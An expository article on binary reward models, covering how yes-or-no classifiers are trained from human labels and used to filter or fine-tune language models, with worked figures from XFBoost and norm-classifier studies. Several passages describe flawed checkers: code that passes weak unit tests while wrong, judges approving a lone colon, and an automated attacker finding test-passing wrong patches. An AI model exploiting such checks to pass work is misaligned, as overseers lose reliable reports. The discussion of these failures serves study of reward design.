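# Using a yes-or-no reward model to filter a language model's text and to fine-tune it

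## The method in outline and the ideas it rests on

A yes-or-no reward model, also called a binary reward model, is a classifier that predicts whether people would find a piece of machine-written text acceptable. It returns only 1 (acceptable) or 0 (not acceptable). To build one, developers ask people to mark samples of a language model's output as acceptable or not, then train a second model to predict those labels. Developers can use the reward model to filter the language model's output. They can also use its labels as rewards and penalties to fine-tune the language model, which means training it further.

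*XFBoost* (Peng and Sollami, 2022) uses a language model that writes product descriptions for online clothing shops from a photograph and a title. For an item titled "Floral Print Maxi Dress", the model praised the ruffled hem and the cap sleeves, but the dress in the photograph has no cap sleeves. The sentence is fluent, so a grammar check would pass it, and only someone who looks at the picture can see the mistake. Human raters marked it as unacceptable. They accepted another description of the same dress, which described only the hem and the print. They also rejected a line that called a logo tank top a homage to the founder Thomas Burberry, because nothing in the photograph or title supported so specific a claim. A classifier then learned to predict such marks from the image, the title and the text.

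Write $C(s)$ for the classifier's label on a sentence $s$, with 1 for acceptable. (Anyone who goes back to the original should know that Peng and Sollami code their table of examples the other way round, with 0 for the preferred text. Their training formula has 1 for acceptable.)

### Where the classifier acts

When the classifier works as a filter, the language model drafts a description and the classifier labels it. If the label is 0, the system discards the draft and the model writes another, until one gets a 1. The shopper sees only that last draft. The language model's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour, don't change, so the model is just as likely as before to invent cap sleeves for the next dress.

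Fine-tuning changes the weights. The model writes a large batch of descriptions, the classifier labels them all, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights with the aim of making sentences like the accepted ones more probable and sentences like the rejected ones less so. Afterwards the shop can run the model without any classifier attached. Peng and Sollami use the classifier in both places, with the filter as an optional last step of generation. (The "boost" in the system's name is something else: a rule that raises the probability of words matching features detected in the photograph. It works word by word and does not involve the classifier.)

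Filtering and fine-tuning both depend on $C(s)$ approximating a person's judgment reasonably well. If the classifier cannot distinguish cap sleeves from no sleeves, the filter lets through a sentence that confuses the two, and training does not discourage it.

### A language model as a probability distribution

A language model takes the words so far and gives a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be pieces of words.) The probability of a whole sentence $s$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its words:

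$$\pi(s \mid x) = \prod_i \pi(w_i \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

To sample from the model, a program picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same photograph and title can therefore yield many different descriptions. The cap-sleeves sentence came from one of them, and it is more useful to know what share of them have a similar fault.

Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so people use logarithms. If a three-word sentence has word probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, its probability is 0.0125 and its log-probability is about −4.38. Flipping the sign and dividing by the number of words gives 1.46, the sentence's cross-entropy loss. Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy loss on human-written text, which raises the probabilities of the words in that text.

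That kind of training needs examples of the text one wants. To train a model to avoid certain content, a developer would need a large collection of suitable writing, which often doesn't exist. Verdicts on the model's own output are easier to get. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that can use them. A system tries things, receives a number for each try (the reward), and adjusts itself to raise the average reward. Here the language model is called a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability given the prompt.

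With a yes-or-no reward, the average reward is the acceptance rate $p$, the fraction of samples the classifier accepts. If it accepts 60 of every 100 samples, $p$ is 0.6. Filtering discards the other 40 and leaves $p$ at 0.6, while fine-tuning is meant to raise $p$.

Raising it takes a trick, because neural networks normally learn by calculus. The algorithm asks how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and here there is nothing to differentiate: the model picked definite words and the classifier returned a bare 0 or 1. The standard way round comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. His REINFORCE rule changes each weight $w$ by

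$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(s \mid x)}{\partial w}$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size, $r$ the reward and $b$ a baseline, a reference level that must not depend on the sentence just sampled. The derivative gives the direction in which the weight should move to make the sampled sentence more probable. The reward decides how far to go, and a reward below the baseline reverses the step. Williams proved that with one common step size the average of these changes points along the gradient of expected reward. So the rule climbs towards a higher $p$ without ever looking inside the classifier. With $b = 0$ and labels of 0 and 1, a rejected sentence changes nothing and all the learning comes from accepted ones; with $b$ set near $p$, rejected sentences push their own probability down.

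The rule depends on luck, since the model can learn only from sentences it happens to produce. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured this with a toy task in which a model earned a reward of 1 only if its output contained a particular film quotation. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A model that began near 0.5% never learned it. The two models also differ in size, but models that Clay and colleagues had first trained to make the quotation less likely failed too, so the starting probability looks like the main cause.

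Nor does a high acceptance rate guarantee usable text. A model could reach $p = 1$ by writing one safe sentence for every dress in the shop. To discourage this, developers often measure how far the fine-tuned policy $\pi$ has moved from the base model $\pi_0$, the model as it was before reward-based training. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_s \pi(s \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(s \mid x)}{\pi_0(s \mid x)}$$

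The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $\pi$ favours sentences that are unlikely under the base model. Suppose fine-tuning raises acceptance from 60% to 90% without changing the relative probabilities among the accepted sentences or among the rejected ones. The divergence is then about 0.23. If the model instead collapses onto a single acceptable sentence that the base model would write once in a million draws, acceptance is 100% and the divergence is 13.8.

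With a KL penalty, training maximises the expected reward minus $\tau$ times the divergence. With $\tau = 0.1$ the first model scores roughly 0.88 and the collapsed one −0.38, so training favours the first. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a penalty of this kind to encourage variety and to keep the policy to the kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. They also asked people to judge only style, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

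### The line of descent

Williams wrote about small networks of randomly firing units, but his result applies to any system that draws its outputs from an adjustable probability distribution, including a language model. Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model of that period, with a later policy-gradient algorithm and a reward learned from people. Raters picked the best of four continuations, and the reward model turned these picks into a score on a continuous scale. Ziegler and colleagues had found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores to single texts. A yes-or-no answer is also a judgement on a single text, but a much coarser one. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, built a yes-or-no classifier of social norms from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves properly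 and Goofus never does, so the comic itself supplies the labels. Trained on half of 1,387 sentences from the strip, their best classifier labelled 90.8% of the other half correctly. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, replaced the reward model of Ziegler and colleagues with the comic-trained classifier and fine-tuned GPT-2 to describe less crime, cruelty and rudeness. They gave one verdict per sentence because a single word seldom settles whether a sentence breaks a norm. For example, a sentence may quote an insult in order to condemn it. XFBoost applied the same update to shop descriptions, with a classifier trained on raters' marks, and also used that classifier as a filter.

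Two later papers continued the work with the comic. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) reused the classifier to shape how agents behave when performing tasks in text-based environments, and *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) added the comic's drawings to the classifier's input.

### Yes-or-no rewards in 2025 and 2026

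Rewards of 0 and 1 have since become standard, mostly because of methods that get them from a program instead of from human judgments. In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without human labels. A program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as replacing the reward model with a solution verifier. Developers used it to train DeepSeek-R1 and most of the open reasoning models that followed.

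The training algorithm treats a 1 from a test suite and a 1 from a classifier identically, but they are different kinds of evidence. The first shows that the code passed those tests. The second is a prediction of what people would say, extrapolated from examples, and it can misjudge a sentence in ways that nobody specified or chose. The cap-sleeves classifier is learned, since no short program can decide whether a description suits a photograph.

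Errors are common in programmatic checks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of them. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Tests for code tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong code. An automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs.

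Still, the two kinds of verdict differ in their error rates. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, one study in the survey measured 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances for a rule-based checker, against 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances for a language model acting as judge. Some judges have approved an answer consisting of a single colon. Gupta and Joshi warn against generalizing from this to all rule-based checkers and learned models, since one learned reward model passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. What the check looks at and who built it matter more. The two are also repaired differently. One mathematics checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger, and an engineer who finds such a rule can rewrite it. A classifier has no such rule to rewrite, so fixing it usually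 takes more labels and another round of training.

Programmatic checks don't apply to open-ended work such as medical advice or creative writing, so the usual approach now is to break the judgement into many small yes-or-no questions. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training on such rubrics as increasingly the default. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) describe a judge model that gives each criterion a 1 if the response meets it and a 0 if it doesn't. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults, and the reward is the weighted sum of the verdicts divided by the total of the positive weights. The reward is therefore graded even though each verdict is binary. If a rubric has two merits worth 5 and 3 and a fault worth −4, a response with the first merit and the fault earns (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. Plesner and colleagues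 treat a judge that is always right as an ideal that people and models can only approximate.

A large developer may well use both kinds. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 models using simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the company replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single score, with the model being trained. That model judges responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing.

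Safety classifiers are the existing models most similar to the cap-sleeves classifier, and they are also used both to filter text and to fine-tune language models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes classifiers that check a deployed model's outputs in the context of the conversation. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a classifier that answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it promotes violence, by comparing the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no" and applying a threshold of 0.5 to the score. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a similar safety model supplies a training reward equal to the probability of "safe", with no threshold. Responses scored 0.51 and 0.99 therefore earn different rewards, whereas a yes-or-no label would give both a 1.

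## Training a yes-or-no classifier on human judgements

The classifier learns from text that the language model has written. Human-written text is easier to get, but it seldom contains the faults the classifier has to catch. For example, a copywriter who can see a dress won't describe cap sleeves it doesn't have. The prompts used to generate the training text should also resemble those the model will receive in use.

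### Collecting the verdicts

To check their norm classifier on sentences written by GPT-2, Peng and colleagues hired 70 workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. At least three workers labelled each sentence, and the majority label was treated as correct. Voting helps because careless mistakes tend to cancel. If each worker is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right in $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2$, or about 90%, of cases, and a majority of five in about 94%. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that workers share, which may happen if, for example, the instructions leave it unclear whether a villain's crime counts as a breach of norms.

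People who know the task well still disagree a lot. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. A yes-or-no question should produce more agreement than that, if only because guessing already gives 50%. In a later project on summarising Reddit posts, OpenAI put far more effort into managing its labellers, because the earlier ones had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought average. The company hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, held video calls with them and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers.

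In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained one of their reward models without paid labellers. They labelled a response 1 if a user of the company's chatbot reacted with a heart and 0 otherwise, which gave them a million examples. But a heart doesn't mean "acceptable". Users rarely put one on a refusal, even a proper refusal, so the classifier sometimes penalised those. It was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues therefore kept separate reward models for safety and helpfulness.

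### From verdicts to a classifier

Let $y_i$ be the verdict on text $i$, 1 or 0, and let $q_i$ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that people accept it. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log q_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\,\big]$$

For an accepted text, only the first term of the loss counts. That term is 0.11 if the classifier gave the text a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. If people accept 70 out of 100 texts that look alike to the classifier, the loss on those texts is lowest at $q = 0.7$. The classifier therefore learns a probability, and a threshold, usually 0.5, turns it into the label $C(s)$.

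The classifier is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. Peng and Sollami reused the design of their description-writing model and trained the classifier in two stages. The first stage needed no human labels, because the classifier learned from real descriptions in a fashion dataset to distinguish a product's own description from that of another product in the same category. In the second stage, they trained it on machine-written descriptions that people had labelled.

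Some of the rejected descriptions contradicted the picture, as the cap sleeves did, and others were over-specific, like the homage to Thomas Burberry. The first stage probably prepares the classifier better for contradictions, since a borrowed description will often get the garment wrong. But training on genuine shop copy could teach the classifier to accept over-specific claims, because the people who write that copy know the brand and may well mention its founder.

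The last step is to test the classifier on new samples from the same language model. A classifier can partly memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it will judge new text. Han and colleagues tested theirs on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example.

### The published accuracy figures

The table gives the share of texts on which each classifier agreed with the human or dataset label. "Corpus text" is writing from the original dataset, and "generated text" comes from the language model.

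| Classifier | Generated text | Corpus text |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and Sollami, without product attributes | 79.2% | 70.6% |
| Peng and Sollami, with product attributes | 83.0% | 72.3% |
| Peng and colleagues, Plotto (a catalogue of plot ideas) | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Peng and colleagues, science-fiction plot summaries | 82.1% | 87.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, ROCstories (everyday stories) | 90.6% | 94.6% |
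| Peng and colleagues, toxic comments | 86.8% | 94.3% |
| Peng and colleagues, sentiment of reviews | 88.1% | 93.9% |

Giving the XFBoost classifier product attributes, such as the material, seems to help, but the evidence is thin. Peng and Sollami don't state the size of their test set, and the labelled descriptions came from only 150 products. If the test set had 100 descriptions, the standard error on an accuracy of 80% would be 4 points, about as large as the gain. Their classifier also did worse on corpus text than on generated text. This makes sense because the corpus test used descriptions borrowed from other products. A description of one black T-shirt may suit another, and then no classifier can tell which description is the original.

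Peng and colleagues found the reverse, with accuracy 4 to 8 points lower on generated text than on corpus text. The error rate roughly doubles, from about 10% to 19% on Plotto and from 6% to 13% on toxic comments, though they considered the shift between the two kinds of text likely inconsequential. Some of the increase may come from the labels, since workers judged the generated sentences afresh while the corpus sentences already had labels.

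The classifier trained on the *Goofus & Gallant* comic needed only a little further training for Plotto and the science fiction. It transferred poorly to ROCstories, which are five-sentence stories about events such as going for a jog or taking a test at school, so Peng and colleagues had to collect new labels and train a classifier directly on them. The best figure for norms on generated text, 90.6%, therefore comes from a classifier that was not trained on the comic.

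### What accuracy hides

A classifier can accept a bad text or reject a good one, and accuracy lumps the two errors together. The true-positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that the classifier accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of unacceptable texts that it accepts. Take 1,000 descriptions, of which people would accept 600, and two invented classifiers:

| | Good texts accepted (of 600) | Bad texts accepted (of 400) | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
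|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 580 | 180 | 97% | 45% | 80% |
| Strict | 420 | 20 | 70% | 5% | 80% |

If the shop filters with the lenient classifier, nearly a quarter of the descriptions it publishes are faulty. With the strict classifier, about one in 22 is faulty, but the shop discards 180 good descriptions. In fine-tuning, the lenient classifier approves 180 bad sentences, while the strict one penalises 180 good ones.

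Peng and Sollami report only accuracy, which doesn't show whether a classifier wrongly rejects text more often than it wrongly accepts it. A rough estimate is possible for Peng and colleagues' classifier. Of the sentences GPT-2 wrote after training on Plotto, the classifier marked 81% as breaking norms and people marked 73%. If the 19% error rate also holds for these sentences, the classifier wrongly rejected about 13.5% of all sentences and wrongly accepted about 5%. Since people found only 27% acceptable, the classifier rejected around half of the acceptable sentences and accepted about 7% of the unacceptable ones. The estimate is imprecise because it combines samples of about 50 and 100 sentences, but the direction is probably right, since the classifier also marked more sentences as breaking norms than people did on the other two story corpora.

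The quality of accepted text also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of the model's texts that people would accept. If the prompts are hard and only 5% of the texts are acceptable, the strict classifier accepts 35 good texts and about 48 bad ones out of 1,000, so most of what it accepts is bad. Its accuracy still rises to 94%, but a program that rejects everything would score 95%.

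Hearts on chatbot messages are even more lopsided. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so a classifier that never predicts a heart is about 99.9% accurate. Instead of accuracy, Han and colleagues reported the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen message with a heart scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. It doesn't depend on how common hearts are. Their classifier got 0.85, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

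### Calibration and the threshold

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people accept the texts. For example, people should accept about 80% of the texts that it scores at 0.8. Cross-entropy training encourages calibration, but only for the mix of labels in the training data, which developers often change. Han and colleagues raised the share of messages with hearts from 0.1% to 10% to give the classifier enough positive examples.

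The distortion is easy to work out. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, use a standard formula for it. In this case the log-odds of a heart, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, rise by

$$\log\frac{0.10}{0.001} - \log\frac{0.90}{0.999} \approx 4.7$$

A message with a true 1% chance of a heart would then get a score of about 0.53. Rho and Lee advise against rebalancing. That seems too strict for plain yes-or-no labels, where the shift is the same for every text and a developer who knows the true rate can subtract it. The shift also matters little when comparing whole models. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the measured change in heart reactions. But a filter with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would make serious errors, such as accepting a message with only a 1% chance of a heart.

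Once the probabilities can be trusted, the threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let $c_{\mathrm{bad}}$ be the cost of accepting a bad text and $c_{\mathrm{good}}$ the cost of rejecting a good one. Accepting a text has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,c_{\mathrm{bad}}$ and rejecting it $q\,c_{\mathrm{good}}$, so accepting is cheaper when

$$q > \frac{c_{\mathrm{bad}}}{c_{\mathrm{bad}} + c_{\mathrm{good}}}$$

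If a false claim about a dress costs the shop nine times as much as a wasted draft, the threshold should be 0.9.

The threshold should be higher still if the system draws many samples and keeps the one with the top score, because the highest of 32 noisy scores is more likely to be an overestimate than a single score is. Rho and Lee collect scores on hard prompts, where the model rarely writes anything acceptable. Let $F(t)$ be the share of these scores at or below $t$, with 0 as the ordinary cut-off on their scale. For $n$ samples they choose the threshold $t_n$ so that

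$$[F(t_n)]^n = F(0)$$

Raising the threshold as the system draws more samples keeps the chance that a hard prompt yields an accepted text the same. In a test, a small model wrote film reviews and a sentiment classifier replaced the human raters. The threshold was 0.26 for 4 samples and 0.75 for 32. With up to 32 samples in two rounds of 16, the raised thresholds cut the false-positive rate from 54.1% to 15.8%.

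### Verdicts, comparisons and grades

Most reward models trained on human feedback learn from comparisons instead of single verdicts. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such picks into a score $r$ for each text. A recent example is the reward model for AI mathematics tutors in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026). The probability that text $a$ beats text $b$ is

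$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the picks that people made.

Only differences between scores enter the formula. Add 10 to the score of every description of one dress and all the predictions stay the same. The scores can rank the descriptions, but they can't show whether any of them is fit to publish. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, give the example of a response with a score of −14.5, which means nothing without the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Rho and Lee's remedy is to let raters reject everything on offer. They fix the score of rejection at 0, so that a positive score means "better than nothing":

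$$P(\text{rater picks text } i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

With only one text, this is $\sigma(R)$, and the training loss becomes the binary cross-entropy above. A yes-or-no judgement is in effect a comparison between the text and no text.

A yes-or-no verdict does not record differences between texts that get the same answer. A dull but correct description and a lively, correct one both get a 1. We can learn which of two texts is better only when their verdicts differ, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$ for independent samples at acceptance rate $p$. At $p = 0.6$ that is 48% of pairs, and at $p = 0.95$ it is under 10%. Single verdicts are therefore most informative for a model that still fails often. Rho and Lee similarly suggest that ordinary comparisons may be enough once raters almost never reject everything.

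Grades would keep more information than yes-or-no labels if people could give them consistently. Wang and colleagues chose yes or no because people differ on what separates a 3 from a 4 on a five-point scale. *SoliReward* (2025), on reward models for generated video, raises the same objection to grades. It also criticizes comparisons, because raters add noise when they have to choose between two equally good clips. It cites agreement of about 89% for yes-or-no checklists. *WildReward* (2026) instead sorts users' reactions into four ordered levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

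It is less clear which format takes the least work. A rater comparing two texts has to read both to give one answer, but reads the prompt only once. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four texts at a time to make more use of each reading of the prompt. *PaTaRM* (2025) nevertheless describes judgements of single texts as more expensive, because someone has to write down the criteria. Judging single texts can also take less computation. As *RewardAnything* (2025) points out, a judge that has to see two texts at once needs $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons to rank $n$ texts. For 16 drafts that is 120 comparisons, while a classifier needs 16 readings. A Bradley–Terry model also needs only 16, since it scores each text separately once trained.

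Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, worked out mathematically when comparisons help. They split the reward into a part that depends on the text and a part that depends only on the prompt. If raters are stricter about tank tops than about dresses, subtracting the rewards of two descriptions of the same tank top cancels the strictness, whereas the strictness can distort a model trained on single rewards. But differences can be noisier, and for linear models neither method is always better. The proofs cover numerical rewards and squared errors, so they apply to yes-or-no labels only by analogy. They also concern picking the best text for a given prompt, whereas a filter has to detect when every draft for a prompt is bad, which requires the part of the reward that subtraction cancels.

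Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, kept one text at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A classifier trained on these single labels predicted people's preferences only 3% less accurately than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. The test arguably put the classifier at a disadvantage, because the better of two bad answers was still labelled 1. For image generation, *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) found that a reward model trained on absolute scores led to better pictures than one trained on pairs.

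Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison for text. They started from written feedback on about 40,000 pairs of responses and had a language model extract yes-or-no judgements on particular principles, such as "clarity: yes". They dropped the 13.8% of judgements that came out as "partially". They also dropped every principle that the other annotators of the same response hadn't mentioned in some form, which cut 1.2 million judgements to about 100,000. Three volunteers then checked a sample, and a majority of them agreed with the extracted judgement 88.9% of the time.

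On RM-Bench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better response, a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses scored 78.5. A classifier trained only on whether a response was helpful scored 79.9, and the classifier that received a named principle with each response scored 83.6. So replacing comparisons with one broad yes-or-no question made little difference, and most of the gain came from asking a more specific question. The classifier with named principles led the Bradley–Terry model by 80.5 to 64.2 on the hardest items but trailed it by 85.5 to 89.2 on the easiest.

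## Rejecting outputs when text is generated

A filtering program repeats a short loop:

1. Sample a text $s$ from the language model for the prompt $x$.
2. Run the classifier to get $C(s)$.
3. If the label is 1, publish $s$ and stop.
4. If the label is 0, discard $s$ and go back to step 1.
5. After $K$ failed tries, stop and use a fallback.

Peng and Sollami's XFBoost has no step 5, so its loop could run forever for a garment that the model always gets wrong. Other systems cap the number of tries and differ in what they do when they reach the cap. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered toxic language with a cap of four tries and then used the draft with the lowest toxicity score. This fallback requires the score behind the label, since four labels of 0 don't show which draft is least toxic. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*,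 allowed 25 tries on mathematics questions and then returned an empty answer, which they counted as wrong. A shop that reaches its cap could print the product's title with no description.

Peng and Sollami don't test this optional loop on its own. When they write that they "filter" one model's descriptions, they mean the rule that boosts words matching the photograph. We therefore have to infer the loop's effect on quality from the classifier's error rates or from other systems.

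### What the loop samples from

Suppose there is no cap and the acceptance rate for some prompt is $p$. The loop returns a particular accepted sentence $s$ on try $k$ if the first $k-1$ drafts fail and the next one is $s$. Adding up over all $k$ gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{acc}}(s \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-p)^{k-1}\,\pi_0(s \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(s \mid x)}{p}$$

for accepted sentences and 0 for all others. This is the base model's distribution conditioned on acceptance. Every accepted sentence becomes more probable by the same factor, $1/p$, so a dull description that was twice as likely as a lively one is still twice as likely.

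The average number of tries is $1/p$, where $p$ is the acceptance rate. That is 1.7 tries at a rate of 0.6 and 20 at a rate of 0.05. The number varies a lot, and at a rate of 0.05, about 8% of runs still have no accepted draft after 50 tries. Each try requires generating one draft and running the classifier once, so the average compute per published text is the compute for one try divided by $p$. This estimate can be too low because bad drafts may be longer than good ones. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports that correct samples were shorter than incorrect ones in every workload tested, and that prompts with lower pass rates produced longer outputs.

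The KL divergence from the base model is easy to calculate, because the ratio $\pi_{\mathrm{acc}}/\pi_0$ is $1/p$ for every sentence that the loop can return:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{acc}} \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\ln p$$

That is 0.51 at $p = 0.6$ and 3.0 at $p = 0.05$. No other distribution made up entirely of accepted text is closer to the base model. If $\pi$ is any such distribution, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{acc}}) - \ln p$$

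and the first term on the right can't be negative. The model that writes one safe sentence for every dress also has an acceptance rate of 100%, but its divergence was 13.8. Dorner and colleagues proved a connection with training. As the weight $\tau$ of the KL penalty shrinks towards 0, the policy that maximises the penalised reward converges to $\pi_{\mathrm{acc}}$. An actual training run may end up somewhere else, since it only approximates that optimum.

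### Drawing a fixed number of drafts

Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. With a yes-or-no score, all the accepted drafts tie, so the program picks one at random. The method fails only if the classifier rejects every draft, which happens with probability $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the probability that it accepts a given draft. With four drafts, the probability of failure is 2.6% at $p = 0.6$ and 81% at $p = 0.05$.

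A loop with a cap of $n$ tries that publishes its last draft regardless has exactly the same output distribution. The difference is in cost. At $p = 0.6$, a loop capped at four tries writes 1.6 drafts on average, while best-of-4 always writes four. But best-of-$n$ can write its drafts at the same time, so the reader waits less. Dorner and colleagues suspect that this, together with the loop's unpredictable cost, is why researchers have paid the loop little attention as a way to improve answers. (With a graded score, best-of-$n$ picks the top scorer, and a large $n$ may then lead to over-optimisation.)

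$(1-p)^n$ often underestimates the failure rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that failure falls exponentially only if the samples are independent and the selection is perfect, and that real curves are often shallower. Differences between prompts also flatten the curve. Suppose half of a shop's products have an acceptance rate of 0.95 and the other half 0.25. The average is still 0.6, but best-of-4 now fails on 16% of products instead of 2.6%, and the uncapped loop needs 2.5 tries on average instead of 1.7.

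### How much bad text gets through

Acceptance by the classifier isn't acceptance by people. Let $b$ be the share of the model's drafts that people would reject, $T$ the classifier's true-positive rate and $F$ its false-positive rate. The loop accepts good drafts at a rate of $(1-b)T$ and bad ones at a rate of $bF$, so

$$p = (1-b)\,T + b\,F, \qquad \text{share of bad text after filtering} = \frac{b\,F}{(1-b)\,T + b\,F}$$

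The filter multiplies the odds that a text is bad by $F/T$. The lenient and strict classifiers in the previous section were both 80% accurate, but the lenient one multiplies these odds by 0.47 and the strict one by 0.07. The strict one needs 2.3 drafts per published text, compared with 1.3 for the lenient one.

Peng and colleagues used their norm classifier only for fine-tuning, but their published figures are enough to estimate how well it would work as a filter. People judged 26.6% of GPT-2's science-fiction sentences to be bad, and the classifier agreed with people 82.1% of the time. If it is equally accurate on good and bad sentences, it would accept 60.3% of all drafts correctly and 4.8% wrongly. About 7% of the accepted sentences would then be bad, and each accepted sentence would take 1.5 tries on average. For Plotto, people judged 72.9% of the sentences to be bad, and the classifier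 was 81.3% accurate. Under the same assumption, it would accept 22.0% of drafts correctly and 13.7% wrongly, so about 38% of the accepted sentences would be bad, at 2.8 tries each. Accuracy is almost the same in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from how often the language model writes bad sentences.

The assumption of equal error rates fits science fiction, where the classifier would reject 35.0% of the sentences under that assumption and actually rejected 35.1%. It doesn't fit Plotto, where the previous section estimated that the classifier rejects good sentences much more often than it accepts bad ones. The last two columns of the table use error rates that fit both the accuracy and the observed rejection rate.

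| GPT-2 trained on | Bad before filtering | Bad after filtering, equal error rates | Tries | Bad after filtering, fitted error rates | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 27% | 7% | 1.5 | 7% | 1.5 |
| ROCstories | 58% | 13% | 2.3 | 5% | 2.8 |
| Plotto | 73% | 38% | 2.8 | 28% | 5.3 |

The fitted Plotto filter lets bad text through less often but needs almost twice as many tries. The Plotto and ROCstories samples are small, so those figures could easily be off by several points.

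### Why more tries don't fix it

Raising the cap doesn't reduce the 7% or the 38%. Each try starts afresh, so for a given prompt, a sentence that passes on the fortieth try is just as likely to be bad as one that passes on the first. Running the same classifier again on the accepted sentence doesn't help, because it gives the same label. A second classifier with independent errors would help, but one trained on the same labels would probably share many of the first one's mistakes.

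*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed this limit for computer code, with a set of unit tests as the filter. One model, for example, had to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. Its code turned decimals into whole numbers but still passed, because the basic tests contained only whole numbers.

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often this happens on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of programming tasks, using extended versions that have many more tests. They counted a solution as a false acceptance if it passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. The rate of false acceptances fell nearly linearly as a model's accuracy on a single try rose. If a strong model's first attempts are right more often than a weak model's accepted solutions, the weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it gets.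 False acceptances were also worse in other ways, such as ignoring the naming style the prompt asked for.

Across many prompts, extra tries can even make the published text worse. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time on good and bad text alike. For half of the shop's products, 10% of drafts are bad, and for the other half, 90% are. With one try per product, 20% of the published descriptions are bad. With unlimited tries, 36% are bad, because the shop now publishes a description for every product in the second half, and 69% of those descriptions are bad.

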